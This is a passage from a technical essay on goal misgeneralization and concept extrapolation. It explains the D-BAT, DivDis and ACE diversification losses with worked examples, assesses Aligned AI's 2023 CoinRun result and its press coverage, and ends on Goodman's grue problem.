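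The reversal occurs because D-BAT trains its models one after the other. The first learns the rule the network learns most readily, and the second learns to contradict it. This leads to the right answer if the unlabelled images all contradict that rule, but much less reliably if only half of them do. A designer who doesn't know which proxy the network will learn therefore can't tell which unlabelled data to collect.

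Getting models to disagree usefully is also difficult at larger scale. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained groups of five models on ImageNet and counted how many different answers each group gave per image. On slightly corrupted photographs, independently trained models averaged 1.09 answers, while DivDis and D-BAT both averaged 1.04. They did not test D-BAT at its best, because they trained its models simultaneously and adjusted only the last two layers. One version of their own method, which encourages disagreement on difficult training images, averaged the maximum of 5.00. It also averaged 5.00 on ordinary photographs, so its models disagreed on nearly every image.

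### Is HappyFaces a clustering problem?

Koen, a commenter on the HappyFaces post, thought the benchmark looked like clustering, the task of sorting unlabelled data into groups. His simple solution starts by dividing the unlabelled images into four clusters. It then uses the labelled images to identify two of them, smiling faces marked HAPPY and unsmiling faces marked SAD. One classifier counts the third cluster as happy and the fourth as sad, and the other does the reverse.

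Koen did not expect this approach to win, because the first step ignores useful information in the labels. He suggested that semi-supervised clustering, a more specialized method, would do better. He added that if general clustering failed, that might be a sign that two classifiers are too few to prepare for every way the data could split.

His solution relies on knowing what the benchmark tests for. Once two clusters are identified, there are four ways to label the other two, and he leaves out the "and" and "or" rules. Real faces also differ in age, lighting and much else, so an algorithm might not find the four intended clusters.

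Other commenters discussed how to stop contestants from cropping each image into a face and a word. One answer was to ask them not to cheat by using their own knowledge of the features. Koen agreed that using such knowledge would be cheating on a benchmark, but said he would want a safety product he bought to include it.

Aligned AI agreed that companies should employ engineers who know the product. It said HappyFaces looks like a training set but is meant as a toy model of monitoring a deployed system, where an algorithm would automatically detect and correct unexpected model splintering. The algorithm would assist the engineers who trained and monitored the system. Koen called this "a good way to frame it".

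The reply explains why the algorithm should not be told about faces and words in advance, but it does not show that the task differs from clustering. HappyFaces also makes the monitoring problem easier than it would be in practice. Contestants know there are exactly two features to find, and their algorithms receive a collection of unlabelled images before classifying any of them.

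## ACE: making models disagree on only some inputs

DivDis and D-BAT each work best at one mix rate, which the person running them usually doesn't know. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit et al.) suggests estimating the mix rate and blending the two losses accordingly, or trying to collect unlabelled data with the right rate. Daniels and colleagues instead wrote a loss that needs only a minimum mix rate. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), published in September 2025, trains two classifiers to disagree confidently on a set share of the unlabelled images and leaves them free to agree or disagree on the rest.

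ACE is a form of self-training, which uses a network's most confident guesses about unlabelled data as training labels. Ordinary self-training would tend to reinforce whichever rule the network already follows. In ACE, each guess is instead a pair of conflicting labels, one for each classifier.

### The loss

As in DivDis, the two classifiers are heads on one shared network. The source loss is the usual classification loss for both heads, averaged over the labelled images:

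L_source = average of [−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y)],

where p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities the heads give to the correct label y.

Two heads that answer "happy" (1) or "sad" (0) can disagree in two ways. An image belongs to disagreement group (1,0) if head 1 answers "happy" and head 2 answers "sad", and to group (0,1) if they answer the other way round. ACE calculates how likely each unlabelled image x is to belong to each group:

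P₁₀(x) = p₁(1) p₂(0) and P₀₁(x) = p₁(0) p₂(1).

The designer chooses a lower bound r̂ on the mix rate. If it is split evenly between the groups, each one gets k = ⌊N r̂/2⌋ of the N unlabelled images, where the brackets mean rounding down. ACE selects the k images with the highest P₁₀ and the k images with the highest P₀₁. This is the "top-k" selection. The target loss covers only these images:

L_target = average of −log P₁₀(x) over the first k + average of −log P₀₁(x) over the second k.

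Training minimizes L_source + λ L_target, where λ sets the weight on disagreement.

At each training step, ACE ranks a batch of images using the current network, selects some based on that ranking, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the selected images. The next step ranks a new batch with the updated network, so an early choice is not permanent.

Self-training can reinforce its early mistakes. A standard remedy is to introduce the guessed labels gradually. ACE does this by starting with a bound of zero and raising it by equal amounts after each pass through the data.

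### Ten unlabelled faces

Suppose there are ten unlabelled HappyFaces images and the designer assumes a mix rate of at least 0.2. Then k = ⌊10 × 0.2/2⌋ = 1, so ACE selects one image per disagreement group. Partway through training, the two heads might give these probabilities.

| Images | Head 1: "happy" | Head 2: "happy" | P₁₀ | P₀₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four smiling faces marked HAPPY | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
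| Four unsmiling faces marked SAD | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One smiling face marked SAD | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| One unsmiling face marked HAPPY | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

The smiling face marked SAD has the highest P₁₀, so ACE selects it for group (1,0). Its group probability is 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42, and its loss is −ln 0.60 − ln 0.70 = 0.51 + 0.36 = 0.87. ACE puts the unsmiling face marked HAPPY in group (0,1), where its loss is 0.82.

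Suppose the update could directly change the heads' answers for the smiling face marked SAD, by taking a step of size 1 on each head's log-odds. Head 1's probability of "happy" would rise from 0.60 to 0.69, moving it towards the expression rule, and head 2's would fall from 0.30 to 0.24, moving it towards the text rule. The group probability would increase to 0.52, reducing the loss to 0.65.

A real update changes the network's weights, so it also changes the answers for similar images. Updating on a few images can therefore teach a general rule. The source loss keeps both heads correct on the labelled images, which resemble the other eight faces in the table.

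Those eight faces add nothing to ACE's target loss. D-BAT's penalty would be 2.35 for each smiling face marked HAPPY and 0.62 for the smiling face marked SAD, so it would push the heads to disagree most on the faces where they should agree.

The selection works in this example because the two conflicting images stand out. They would not stand out if both heads had learned to classify confidently by the text alone, since a smiling face marked SAD would then get the same probabilities as an unsmiling face marked SAD. This is a real possibility, given how confident the networks stayed in the stacked-image experiments on simplicity bias. ACE therefore has to separate the heads before the ranking becomes uninformative.

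### Why confident disagreement might help

Daniels and colleagues claim three advantages for this approach, one of which is that it favors decision boundaries in regions with few examples. The loss on a selected image is low only when both heads are confident about it, so training pushes their boundaries away from that image and others like it. If smiling and unsmiling faces form separate clusters, the expression head's boundary should end up in the gap between them.

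This depends on such a gap existing. Faces with half-smiles could fill it, and confidence would then be a poor guide to where the boundary belongs. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a version of the points-on-a-plane task that suits it well, because the points form four tight clusters with empty space between them. In the earlier version, Lee and colleagues had spread the points evenly over each quadrant.

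Another claimed advantage is that both heads can train together stably, which Pagliardini and colleagues had not managed with D-BAT. A possible reason, based on the formulas, is that once ACE selects an image, its loss is a sum of one term for each head, so each head has a definite target regardless of the other's answer. In D-BAT's loss, the gradient for one model depends on the other model's answer. If the other model is undecided, the gradient is zero, because changing the first model's answer doesn't change the chance of disagreement.

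Having two groups also helps keep jointly trained heads from learning the unwanted rules "smiling and marked HAPPY" and "smiling or marked HAPPY". Whenever these rules disagree, the "or" rule outputs "happy" and the "and" rule does not. One disagreement group would therefore be empty, and ACE would assign this pair a high loss. Plain disagreement does not distinguish this pair from the intended one.

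The last claimed advantage is that ACE's loss can be a proper scoring rule, meaning that the true concepts minimize it. Daniels and colleagues proved that it is one if and only if the lower bound for each disagreement group is no higher than that group's true share of the unlabelled data.

A perfect expression classifier and a perfect text classifier, both completely certain, give a group probability of 1 to every image that belongs to the group and 0 to every other image. If at least k images belong, ACE selects only images with probability 1, and their loss is −log 1 = 0, the lowest value possible. If fewer than k belong, ACE has to select an image from outside the group, and the correct pair incurs a loss on it.

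### Setting the bound too high

Suppose the designer had assumed a mix rate of at least 0.4 for the same ten faces. ACE would select two images per group, but only one image belongs in each. If the heads are correct and 99% sure of every answer, a properly selected image adds about 0.02 to the loss. An extra image, such as a smiling face marked HAPPY, adds −ln(0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 4.6.

The heads could avoid this penalty by misclassifying some images. If head 2 classified one smiling face marked HAPPY as "sad", group (1,0) would have its second image. One more mistake would fill group (0,1). An incorrect pair of classifiers would then have a lower target loss than the correct pair.

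If the assumed rate r̂ is higher than the true rate r and both groups are equally common, one of the heads must misclassify a share r̂ − r of the images to bring the target loss to zero. With an assumed rate of 50% and a true rate of 10%, that is 40 images out of 100, the same number as in the earlier DivDis example, so the proof shows no advantage for ACE over DivDis in this case. As with DivDis, having to fit the labelled images discourages these mistakes.

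Knowing the overall mix rate may not be enough, because the bound has to hold for each group separately. CelebA-CC is a set of celebrity photographs in which every labelled woman is blond and every labelled man has dark hair. When half the unlabelled photographs break this pattern, dark-haired women make up 49% of the unlabelled set and blond men only 1%. An overall bound of 0.1 is far below the true mix rate of 0.5, but splitting it evenly between the two groups assumes that at least 5% of the photographs show blond men. ACE would then look for three blond men in each batch of 64 photographs, although more than half the batches would contain none.

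For unbalanced data like this, Daniels and colleagues used a version of the loss that sets a single bound on the groups together. This version is more flexible, but it no longer protects against the "and" and "or" pair if all the disagreement can come from one group.

Training in batches can also cause problems when the bound is exactly right. The proof avoids this by treating the unlabelled data as one fixed set, but in the image experiments ACE saw 64 unlabelled images at a time. With a true and assumed mix rate of 10% and balanced groups, it selects three images per group, and a random batch has fewer than three in a given group about 37% of the time. Training then puts some pressure on the heads to disagree about an image on which they should agree.

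Setting the bound too low is safer than setting it too high, but it gives less guidance. If the bound is 0.2 and the true mix rate is 0.5, the heads can satisfy ACE by disagreeing on two out of five conflicting images and both following the text on the rest. With a bound of zero, ACE is ordinary training, which also satisfies the condition in the proof. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that a proper scoring rule is not enough to find the right concepts. The best bound is as high as possible without exceeding the true rate.

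### Six datasets

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE with DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets, all with a complete spurious correlation in the labelled data. Five were the clustered points on a plane, digits paired with clothing, digits paired with vehicles, Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. In the sixth, Multi-NLI-CC-Binary, the task is to tell whether two sentences contradict each other. In the labelled pairs, every contradiction contains a negation word such as "not" and no other pair does.

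The experiments varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1.0 and ran ACE with two fixed bounds, 0.1 and 0.5 (called ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5). Every method produced two classifiers, and the main score was their accuracy on both concepts compared with ordinary training, averaged over three random seeds.

Either head can learn either concept, so the researchers used the test data's labels to match heads to concepts before scoring them. The scores therefore measure whether training produced the right classifiers, but don't test the step of choosing between them. That step may need only a few labels. In Lee and colleagues' tests with complete correlations, DivDis with four target labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

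ACE outperformed the earlier methods when its bound held and was fairly close to the true mix rate. DivDis and D-BAT did worse as the mix rate moved away from the value for which their losses are proper scoring rules. The proofs predict this pattern.

For D-BAT that value is always 100%. For DivDis it is the rate at which the two concepts would conflict if they were statistically independent, which depends on how common each answer is. When each answer is equally common, as in the HappyFaces example, the rate is 50%. In CelebA-CC at a mix rate of 75%, dark hair and women are both so common that independence would also give 75%, so DivDis's assumption is correct. In the sentence data at a mix rate of 10%, independence would give 21%. DivDis therefore depends less on a 50% mix rate than the balanced examples suggest, but a designer would need to know how common the answers are to work out the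 ideal rate.

ACE 0.5 did better on the three realistic datasets (birds, celebrities and sentences) than the proofs might suggest. It had roughly the best worst-group accuracy of any method across the mix rates, including rates well below its assumed 50%. The proof shows that at those lower rates some incorrect pair of classifiers has a lower loss than the correct pair, but gradient training may not find it, especially in only five passes through the image data or two through the text data.

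The gradual increase in the bound helps explain why ACE 0.5 is so robust. Without this increase, ACE 0.5 did substantially worse at low mix rates, while ACE 0.1 did only slightly worse. Training with a small bound first lets the heads separate on the clearest conflicts before the bound becomes too high.

The choice between separate and combined groups also made a large difference. Separate groups worked better on the three balanced datasets, and combined groups on the three unbalanced ones. The main results use the better version for each type of dataset. A designer without target labels would have to guess whether their data was balanced, so choosing a version requires an assumption about the unlabelled data beyond the bound.

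### Choosing settings without target labels

Researchers often tune methods like these using some labelled target data, even though such labels are supposed to be unavailable. Daniels and colleagues instead chose settings such as λ using the total loss on held-out data, which combines the source loss on labelled images with the target loss on unlabelled ones. This loss was almost perfectly correlated with test accuracy for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT it predicted test accuracy well only when the mix rate suited the method.

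For ACE, a lower loss on held-out labelled images tended to go with worse test performance, so that loss alone would have been misleading. This makes sense when the spurious correlation is complete, because a head that learns only the simpler feature gets every labelled example right.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to D-BAT. The researchers tuned its disagreement weight at each dataset's default mix rate, usually close to 50%, and chose weights from 0.01 to 0.3. They report that Pagliardini and colleagues found values from 0.0001 to 0.01 effective, and they expect the best weight to change with the mix rate. D-BAT also needs a separate network for each classifier, so to save computing resources, they trained each network for half as many passes and with half the batch size. A better-tuned D-BAT might lose less accuracy at low mix rates, though the proof about its loss would still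 hold.

### Waterbirds with a few exceptions

The labelled pictures in the standard Waterbirds dataset include a few waterbirds on land and landbirds over water, so the correlation between bird type and background is incomplete. Daniels and colleagues used this dataset to check whether ACE still works when the labels provide some evidence about the right rule. They kept the settings from the previous experiments but did not raise the bound gradually. They again used test data to help identify which head had learned which concept. The table shows percentage accuracy on test pictures, with the spread between runs.

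| Method | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2 | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 ± 2.9 | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4 | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

The methods differ most clearly in background accuracy. Unlike the others, ACE 0.5 learned a good background classifier, even though its labels only identified birds. Its lead over DivDis on birds is small. The paper's text describes ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy as substantially higher, but the caption to the same results calls it comparable. "Comparable" seems fairer, because DivDis varied by about eight points between runs.

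The choice of bound also made a large difference in the table. On the worst group, ACE 0.1 scored 17 points below ACE 0.5 and only slightly above ordinary training. If the "wrong" background is as common in these target pictures as in Waterbirds-CC, a bound of 0.1 is true but leaves most of the useful conflicts unselected.

D-BAT did worse than ordinary training here. Because the labelled data contains exceptions, its first model may learn a mixture of bird and background, and training a second model to disagree with that mixture is not a good way to learn either feature. In a second version of the experiment, the researchers trained one classifier on background labels and the other on bird labels. D-BAT's average accuracy on birds then rose to 89.6%, probably because its first model had learned a cleaner background rule for the second to disagree with. ACE 0.5 reached 75.6% on the worst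 group. These labels help a lot, but to collect them, the designer must already know that the background is the problem.

### Estimating the mix rate

In these tests, the researchers set the bound to 0.1 or 0.5 rather than inferring it from the data. A designer may have relevant knowledge. For example, only one kind of conflict was possible in a test on tampered measurements, so Daniels and colleagues used a single disagreement group. They also proposed a way to estimate the bound from unlabelled data when no such knowledge is available.

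The procedure is to train ACE with many different bounds and compare the resulting losses on held-out data. ACE averages the loss over the images selected for each group, so selecting more images does not automatically raise it. As long as the bound is below the true mix rate, every selected image can be a real conflict, so the loss should stay about the same. Once the bound exceeds the true rate, the selection has to include images on which the correct heads agree, so the loss should rise.

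The ten faces show how large this effect can be. Suppose the heads are correct and 99% sure of every answer. The average loss in each group is 0.02 with a bound of 0.2, but rises to about 2.3 with a bound of 0.4, because each group then contains one real conflict and one image that does not belong. Held-out images matter because a network could memorize which training images to disagree about, which would not help it on new ones.

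Daniels and colleagues tried the procedure on their four image datasets. They varied both the total bound and the bound for the smaller group, then fitted a smooth surface to the resulting losses. The loss gave a very strong signal of the mix rate on the digits-with-clothing and digits-with-vehicles datasets, but only a moderate one on the bird and celebrity datasets.

With a moderate signal, it is unclear how much the loss must rise before a bound counts as too high. The researchers chose the highest bound whose loss was within the "20th percentile", but elsewhere in the paper they describe the threshold as 20% of the range in validation loss, which could select a different bound. They call the threshold ad hoc and say they chose it using the true mix rates and test performance. It worked reasonably well on the data used to choose it, but nobody has shown that it works on other datasets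 or networks.

The estimate also takes many training runs, and it can be too high if the heads learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature. For instance, differences in lighting between photographs might lead to extra disagreements that generalize to new images, so the loss would stay low even at mix rates above the true one.

Daniels and colleagues suggest that future methods could estimate the mix rate during training, by detecting unfamiliar images or measuring the network's uncertainty. Such a method would have to ignore images that are unfamiliar for other reasons. For example, a smiling face marked HAPPY in a strange typeface is new to the network but doesn't show whether the label refers to the face or the word.

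## Aligned AI's CoinRun result of 2023

The tests in the ACE paper all used classifiers, which take no actions. Two years earlier, Aligned AI applied a method with the same name to CoinRun, where agents learn to run right because the coin is always at the end of their training levels. With one answer from a person, the company's agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels with randomly placed coins, compared with 59.13% for an agent with only ordinary training.

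The CoinRun experiment also includes a stage that classifiers do not need, training a policy on the chosen goal.

### Fifty levels and one question

Aligned AI first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin at the right-hand end of every level. The agent then explored 50 new levels, mostly moving right. These levels had the coin in random places and gave no rewards.

ACE learned two reward functions from the rewarded old levels and the unrewarded new ones. R0 treats the right-hand end of the level as the goal, and R1 treats the coin as the goal. If both were perfect, they would score situations as follows:

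| Situation | Where it occurs | R0 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches a coin beside the end wall | Old levels | High | High |
| Agent reaches a coin somewhere else | New levels | Low | High |
| Agent reaches the end wall and finds no coin | New levels | High | Low |
| Agent reaches neither | Both | Low | Low |

CoinRun suits this approach because the real reward is 10 for reaching the coin and 0 otherwise, so a reward function only has to sort situations into two classes, much as a HappyFaces classifier sorts images.

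Moving right is a crude way to explore, but it works in CoinRun. Aligned AI's baseline, a simple right-moving agent, got the coin in 55.50% of test levels. If the explorer did about as well, it touched the coin in roughly 28 of the 50 levels. In some of the others, it would have missed the coin and reached a bare wall. Both situations on which R0 and R1 disagree would therefore have come up several times. In a game where an agent rarely reaches the real goal by chance, the same exploration would produce few examples of it.

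A person then looked at two images, one with a high reward under R0 and one with a high reward under R1, and selected R1 by saying which situation deserved the high reward. Aligned AI trained the agent for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using R1 for the rewards, and tested it on 50,000 levels.

The retraining lasted 100,000 steps. Langosco and colleagues had trained their agents for 200 million steps, 2,000 times as many. An attempt at a level lasts at most 1,000 steps, so the retraining included at least 100 attempts.

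### Four times the gain

Aligned AI reported results for four agents.

| Agent | Levels with coin collected | Gain over baseline (points) | Levels missed, out of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-moving baseline | 55.50% | – | 22,250 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 | 20,435 |
| Prudent agent (pursues R0 and R1) | 65.42% | 9.92 | 17,290 |
| ACE agent (R1, chosen by a person) | 71.70% | 16.20 | 14,150 |

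The company described the ACE agent as more than four times better than the standard agent. This is based on their gains over the baseline, which were 16.20 points for the ACE agent and 3.63 for the standard agent, a ratio of about 4.5. The ACE agent's success rate was 71.70%, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent, so it collected about a fifth more coins and missed about 31% fewer.

Subtracting a baseline makes sense because an agent can often succeed by accident. In the simplified mazes of *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), even an agent acting at random usually reached a goal object before time ran out. But a ratio of two gains depends heavily on the baseline. The same two success rates would give a ratio of 2.4 with a baseline of 50% and a ratio of 12 with a baseline of 58%.

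Aligned AI acknowledges in its paper that its baseline differs from the one in the original CoinRun study. Its baseline agent moves right or jumps right at random, regardless of what is on the screen. The trained agent in the original invisible-coin test could still dodge obstacles, so it probably survived longer and hit more coins by accident than a random agent would.

Some of the standard agent's 3.63 points may therefore reflect better survival rather than attraction to the coin. Aligned AI's choice of baseline makes the result hard to compare with the earlier study, but it does not clearly favor ACE, because the original baseline might well have made the ratio larger.

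The two studies also count failures differently. Langosco and colleagues counted running past the coin separately from dying or getting stuck. Aligned AI's main score does not separate these outcomes, so the ACE agent's 14,150 misses could include all three, although only running past the coin clearly suggests that the agent learned the wrong goal.

Aligned AI also described two levels that show how the agents differ. In one, both agents jump over the coin, but the ACE agent turns around and gets it while the standard agent keeps jumping against the end wall. Turning back is hard to explain if the ACE agent has merely become better at moving right.

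In the other, the coin is on a ledge with monsters behind it. The ACE agent goes straight to the coin, while the standard agent stays at the left of the level. Langosco and colleagues would classify the standard agent's behavior as a capability failure, because the agent never reaches the end of the level. A better goal can evidently prevent some failures that look like a lack of skill, since an agent pursuing only the coin does not need to pass the monsters.

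### The prudent agent

The prudent agent pursued both rewards and needed no answer from a person, so its 65.42% result is the better evidence for the paper's claim that ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment.

The ACE agent received only one bit of human feedback about the new levels, when a person judged which of two situations deserved a high reward. That judgment separated the intended goal from the proxy. Without it, the method has two candidate goals and no basis for preferring the coin.

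The prudent agent's score is also almost exactly halfway between those of the standard agent and the ACE agent ((59.13 + 71.70)/2 = 65.415). Choosing between those two agents with equal probability on each level would give about the same expected score, so the experiment provides no evidence that pursuing both rewards collects more coins than random choice would.

Prudently pursuing both rewards could still reduce risk. Someone who had to choose one reward for all future levels, without asking, might choose R0 and get an agent that keeps running past coins.

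However, satisfying both goals in CoinRun is awkward because reaching the coin ends the level. The agent has to reach the wall first and then come back for the coin, which exposes it to more obstacles. Whether averaging candidate rewards is a good policy in general depends on conflicts like this.

### Comparisons the experiment lacks

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent trained on R1 and had 100,000 extra steps of practice on levels like those in the test. Training another agent on R0 with the same extra practice would separate the effects of these two differences. That agent would presumably still run right, but might survive longer and hit more coins by accident.

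None of the four reported agents provides this comparison. Extra practice probably had a small effect, because the retraining was short and the terrain is similar in both kinds of level. It seems unlikely to explain why the agent turns back for the coin, but it could account for part of the 12.57-point improvement.

Another useful comparison would be an agent trained with the real reward on levels with randomly placed coins, which would show how much of the remaining 28.30% is due to R1. If that agent succeeded 75% of the time after the same amount of training, R1 would be nearly as good as the real reward, whereas a 95% success rate would mean that R1 is missing a lot.

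Trinh and colleagues later trained such an agent as the expert that their ordinary agent could ask for help. Its performance does not give a precise ceiling for ACE, because they show it only in graphs and their training setup differs from Aligned AI's.

Trinh and colleagues' study also suggests that training on the real reward may not produce the best possible performance. They trained a controller on the random-coin levels to choose, at each step, between the ordinary agent's action and the expert's. The combination did much better than the expert alone, even though the expert had trained on the same kind of levels.

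Aligned AI gave one score per type of agent, without a spread across independently trained agents. With 50,000 test levels, the standard error of each success rate is only about 0.2 percentage points, so a lucky selection of levels cannot explain ACE's lead. But that precision applies only to the particular agents tested.

A different random seed can change an agent's goal, as happened in the gem-and-line mazes, and ACE has additional stages that could fail in some runs. The explorer might find too few useful situations, or ACE might learn two rewards that both ignore the coin, in which case a person could not fix this by choosing between them. Knowing how often ACE finds a usable R1 would be at least as informative as knowing how well one retrained agent performs.

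### Repairing the reward, then the policy

ACE learns candidate reward functions from data rather than reading or correcting a goal inside the existing policy. A person's choice of R1 affects the agent's behavior only after the policy is retrained.

The retraining has to use the new levels, because R0 and R1 reward the same behavior on the old ones. This retraining resembles the simpler remedy of placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, except that a learned reward replaces the real one. Designers still need somewhere to retrain the agent where its mistakes will not do serious harm.

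Editing the old policy directly might be difficult, because it may not contain much information about the coin. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The coin made no significant difference at any stage.

Trinh and colleagues found related evidence in the policy. They trained two controllers to decide when the expert should take over, one using the game screen and the other using only the policy's internal representation of it, taken from the second-to-last layer.

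The controller given the game screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The controller given the internal representation called the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. The second controller seemed to respond to ledges, where the expert's choice of jump often mattered.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the policy's internal state does not represent the coin at all, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this test. The controller might have ignored weak information about the coin because ledges were a more useful cue. After all, the original CoinRun agents did respond slightly to the coin.

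Still, working on the reward has an advantage. A policy can discard a feature that was unnecessary for earning reward during training, so someone who only inspected the policy for possible goals might never find "get the coin" among them. A separately learned reward function can recover that feature from the data.

However, retraining can cause goal misgeneralization again. Even if R1 is correct on every new level, the policy might learn a shortcut that happens to earn R1 on those levels. Langosco and colleagues warn that an actor can pursue the wrong goal even if its critic has learned to value situations correctly. Confirming that a learned reward is correct therefore does not show that the policy trained on it has the right goal.

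### A "solved" benchmark

The title of Aligned AI's paper claims that it solves goal misgeneralization, and the abstract presents the result as a step towards autonomous agents that people could trust in new and critical situations. The experiment supports the smaller claim that one human judgment let the company replace a proxy reward with a much better one, and that brief retraining made the agent more successful. The retrained agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

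In its press release, Aligned AI called ACE the first system to surpass the CoinRun benchmark. The original study set no passing score and used the random-coin levels to demonstrate a failure. Its agents did not see the test environment during training, except in experiments that deliberately varied the training levels. ACE explored and trained on levels with random coins, so its score measures something different.

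The press release also states that ACE "figures out to go for the coin" without new reward information, as a human would, but does not mention that a person chose the reward. It then predicts benefits for robots and self-driving cars, which the company had not tested in this experiment.

Kahn (2023), in the *Fortune* article *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, gave a more detailed account but differed from the paper in several places. The article described the 59% score as the best that previous AI software had managed. In the paper, this is the standard agent's score, not the best result from a comparison of methods for preventing misgeneralization. The article also described the baseline agent as acting randomly, although it only moves or jumps to the right.

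The most important difference between Kahn's account and the paper is how ACE's goal is chosen. Kahn says ACE forms two hypotheses, tests which one better explains the new data, and repeats this until it finds a good fit, but in the paper a person chooses the goal.

Unrewarded levels usually cannot show which goal is the intended one, because a coin in the middle of a level is compatible with both. In CoinRun, however, touching the coin ends a level and touching the wall does not, so an agent could use this difference to guess which event was previously rewarded. Aligned AI said it also had methods for choosing a reward without human feedback, but the reported 71.70% came from the version in which a person chose.

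The agent also needed the new levels before it could improve. Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half of the 50 examples and that the company hoped eventually to need none. The article illustrates why this matters with a fatal 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car hit a woman crossing outside a crosswalk. A system that needed dozens of examples, a human answer and further training would not have helped in the first such encounter.

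### Since 2023

Aligned AI kept the algorithm proprietary when it announced the result. Other researchers could see the scores but could not check how ACE had learned R0 and R1. The company said the algorithm and demonstrations would soon be available for testing. Kahn reported that a patent was pending and that the company had recently raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication, the ACE code, or a later test of ACE on a reinforcement learning agent. The original scores are therefore the only direct evidence that ACE can change an agent's goal, though the lack of a replication does not count against them.

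The 2025 paper by Daniels and colleagues gives a full loss function for image and text classifiers that choose between two answers. It describes ACE as a class of algorithms, so Aligned AI may have used a different version in 2023. The paper mentions goal misgeneralization as a reason for the work and cites Langosco and colleagues, but not Aligned AI's CoinRun result. Its proposed applications include monitoring untrusted models and learning from easy examples to handle harder ones.

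Researchers could now try the published loss on CoinRun, since the game's reward has only two values and Langosco and colleagues released their environments and training code. They would need to choose the mix rate carefully, because touching the coin ends the level and so each success supplies only one image of that event. An agent that misses the coin can stand at the bare wall for hundreds of steps and supply hundreds of nearly identical images.

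For example, if 50 explored levels produced 10,000 images and the agent touched the coin away from the wall in 28 levels, those 28 moments would make up only 0.28% of the images. Daniels and colleagues tested no bound below 10%. Even that bound, split equally between the two kinds of disagreement, would assume far too many images of the coin. A replication would have to select the images more evenly, count images near the coin as successes, or use a much lower bound for this kind of disagreement.

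## Which candidate goals a system should consider

Aligned AI's researchers knew before training on CoinRun that the reward could refer to the coin or to the end of the level. But the training levels also fit countless other goals, such as "touch the coin, but only until the end of next year". The same is true of any finite set of examples, so a system that trains several candidate goals needs a way to exclude most of the goals that fit its data. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this point in their 2022 interview.

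### Digits and strokes

The stacked digits from that interview show how fast the candidates multiply. Every labelled image has either two zeros or two ones. If the top and bottom digits are the only features, there are four possible images, and the training labels cover two of them. A rule can assign either label to each of the other two, so 2² = 4 rules fit the training data: use the top digit, use the bottom digit, take the "and" of the two, or take the "or".

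If k binary features always agree in the source data, 2ᵏ − 2 combinations of them are missing, and 2^(2ᵏ − 2) rules fit the labels. Three features allow 64 rules, and four allow 16,384. Armstrong treats every curve as a feature and so counts hundreds of features.

He answers that the unlabelled images show which features vary independently. Suppose they include zeros above ones, but every digit is whole. All the strokes of the top digit still change together, so a rule that uses only its upper-left curve gives the same answers as one that uses the whole digit. The system does not yet need to treat these two rules as separate candidates.

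Selecting one head is risky if the examples that separate the candidate goals arrive only later. A person might look at a zero above a one, say that the top digit is what counts, and select the head that uses the top of the image. That head may rely on a single curve, and nobody can tell, because the curve and the digit have agreed in every example so far (a mix rate of zero). When the first smudged digit arrives, the head may misclassify it, and there will be no other candidate's output to compare it with.

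Armstrong's more serious example is an AI trained on videos of happy people. Its rewards fit both "make people happy" and "produce videos of happy people", and ordinary videos never distinguish the two goals. Here he relies on the system's world model, its general knowledge of how things work, as well as data. A system that knows what a video is could work out that happy people and videos of them can occur separately, even before it encounters an example. Armstrong strongly believes that it would be much easier for such a system to fit the videos to real people's happiness than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, though he said he had not proved it.

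But a system that can imagine separations in advance can imagine far too many of them.

### The blockchain and grue

Filan's example was the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger of transactions that reaches a new maximum length almost every day. Suppose someone has always wanted a high bank balance. Until the chain reaches a certain length, their behavior fits the goal "keep the balance high" and the goal "keep it high until the chain reaches that length, then keep it low" equally well. Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly in this sense and that the number of possible extrapolations keeps growing, but he did not think the number of useful and acceptable ones does.

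The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the same problem in 1955 with the invented word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before a time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. Before t, every record of a green emerald is also a record of a grue one. The same evidence therefore supports both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which conflict about any emerald first examined after t.

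No rule about the form of a definition, such as a ban on mentioning a time, can separate "green" from "grue". Goodman showed this with a second word, "bleen", which swaps the two colors. A person whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time.

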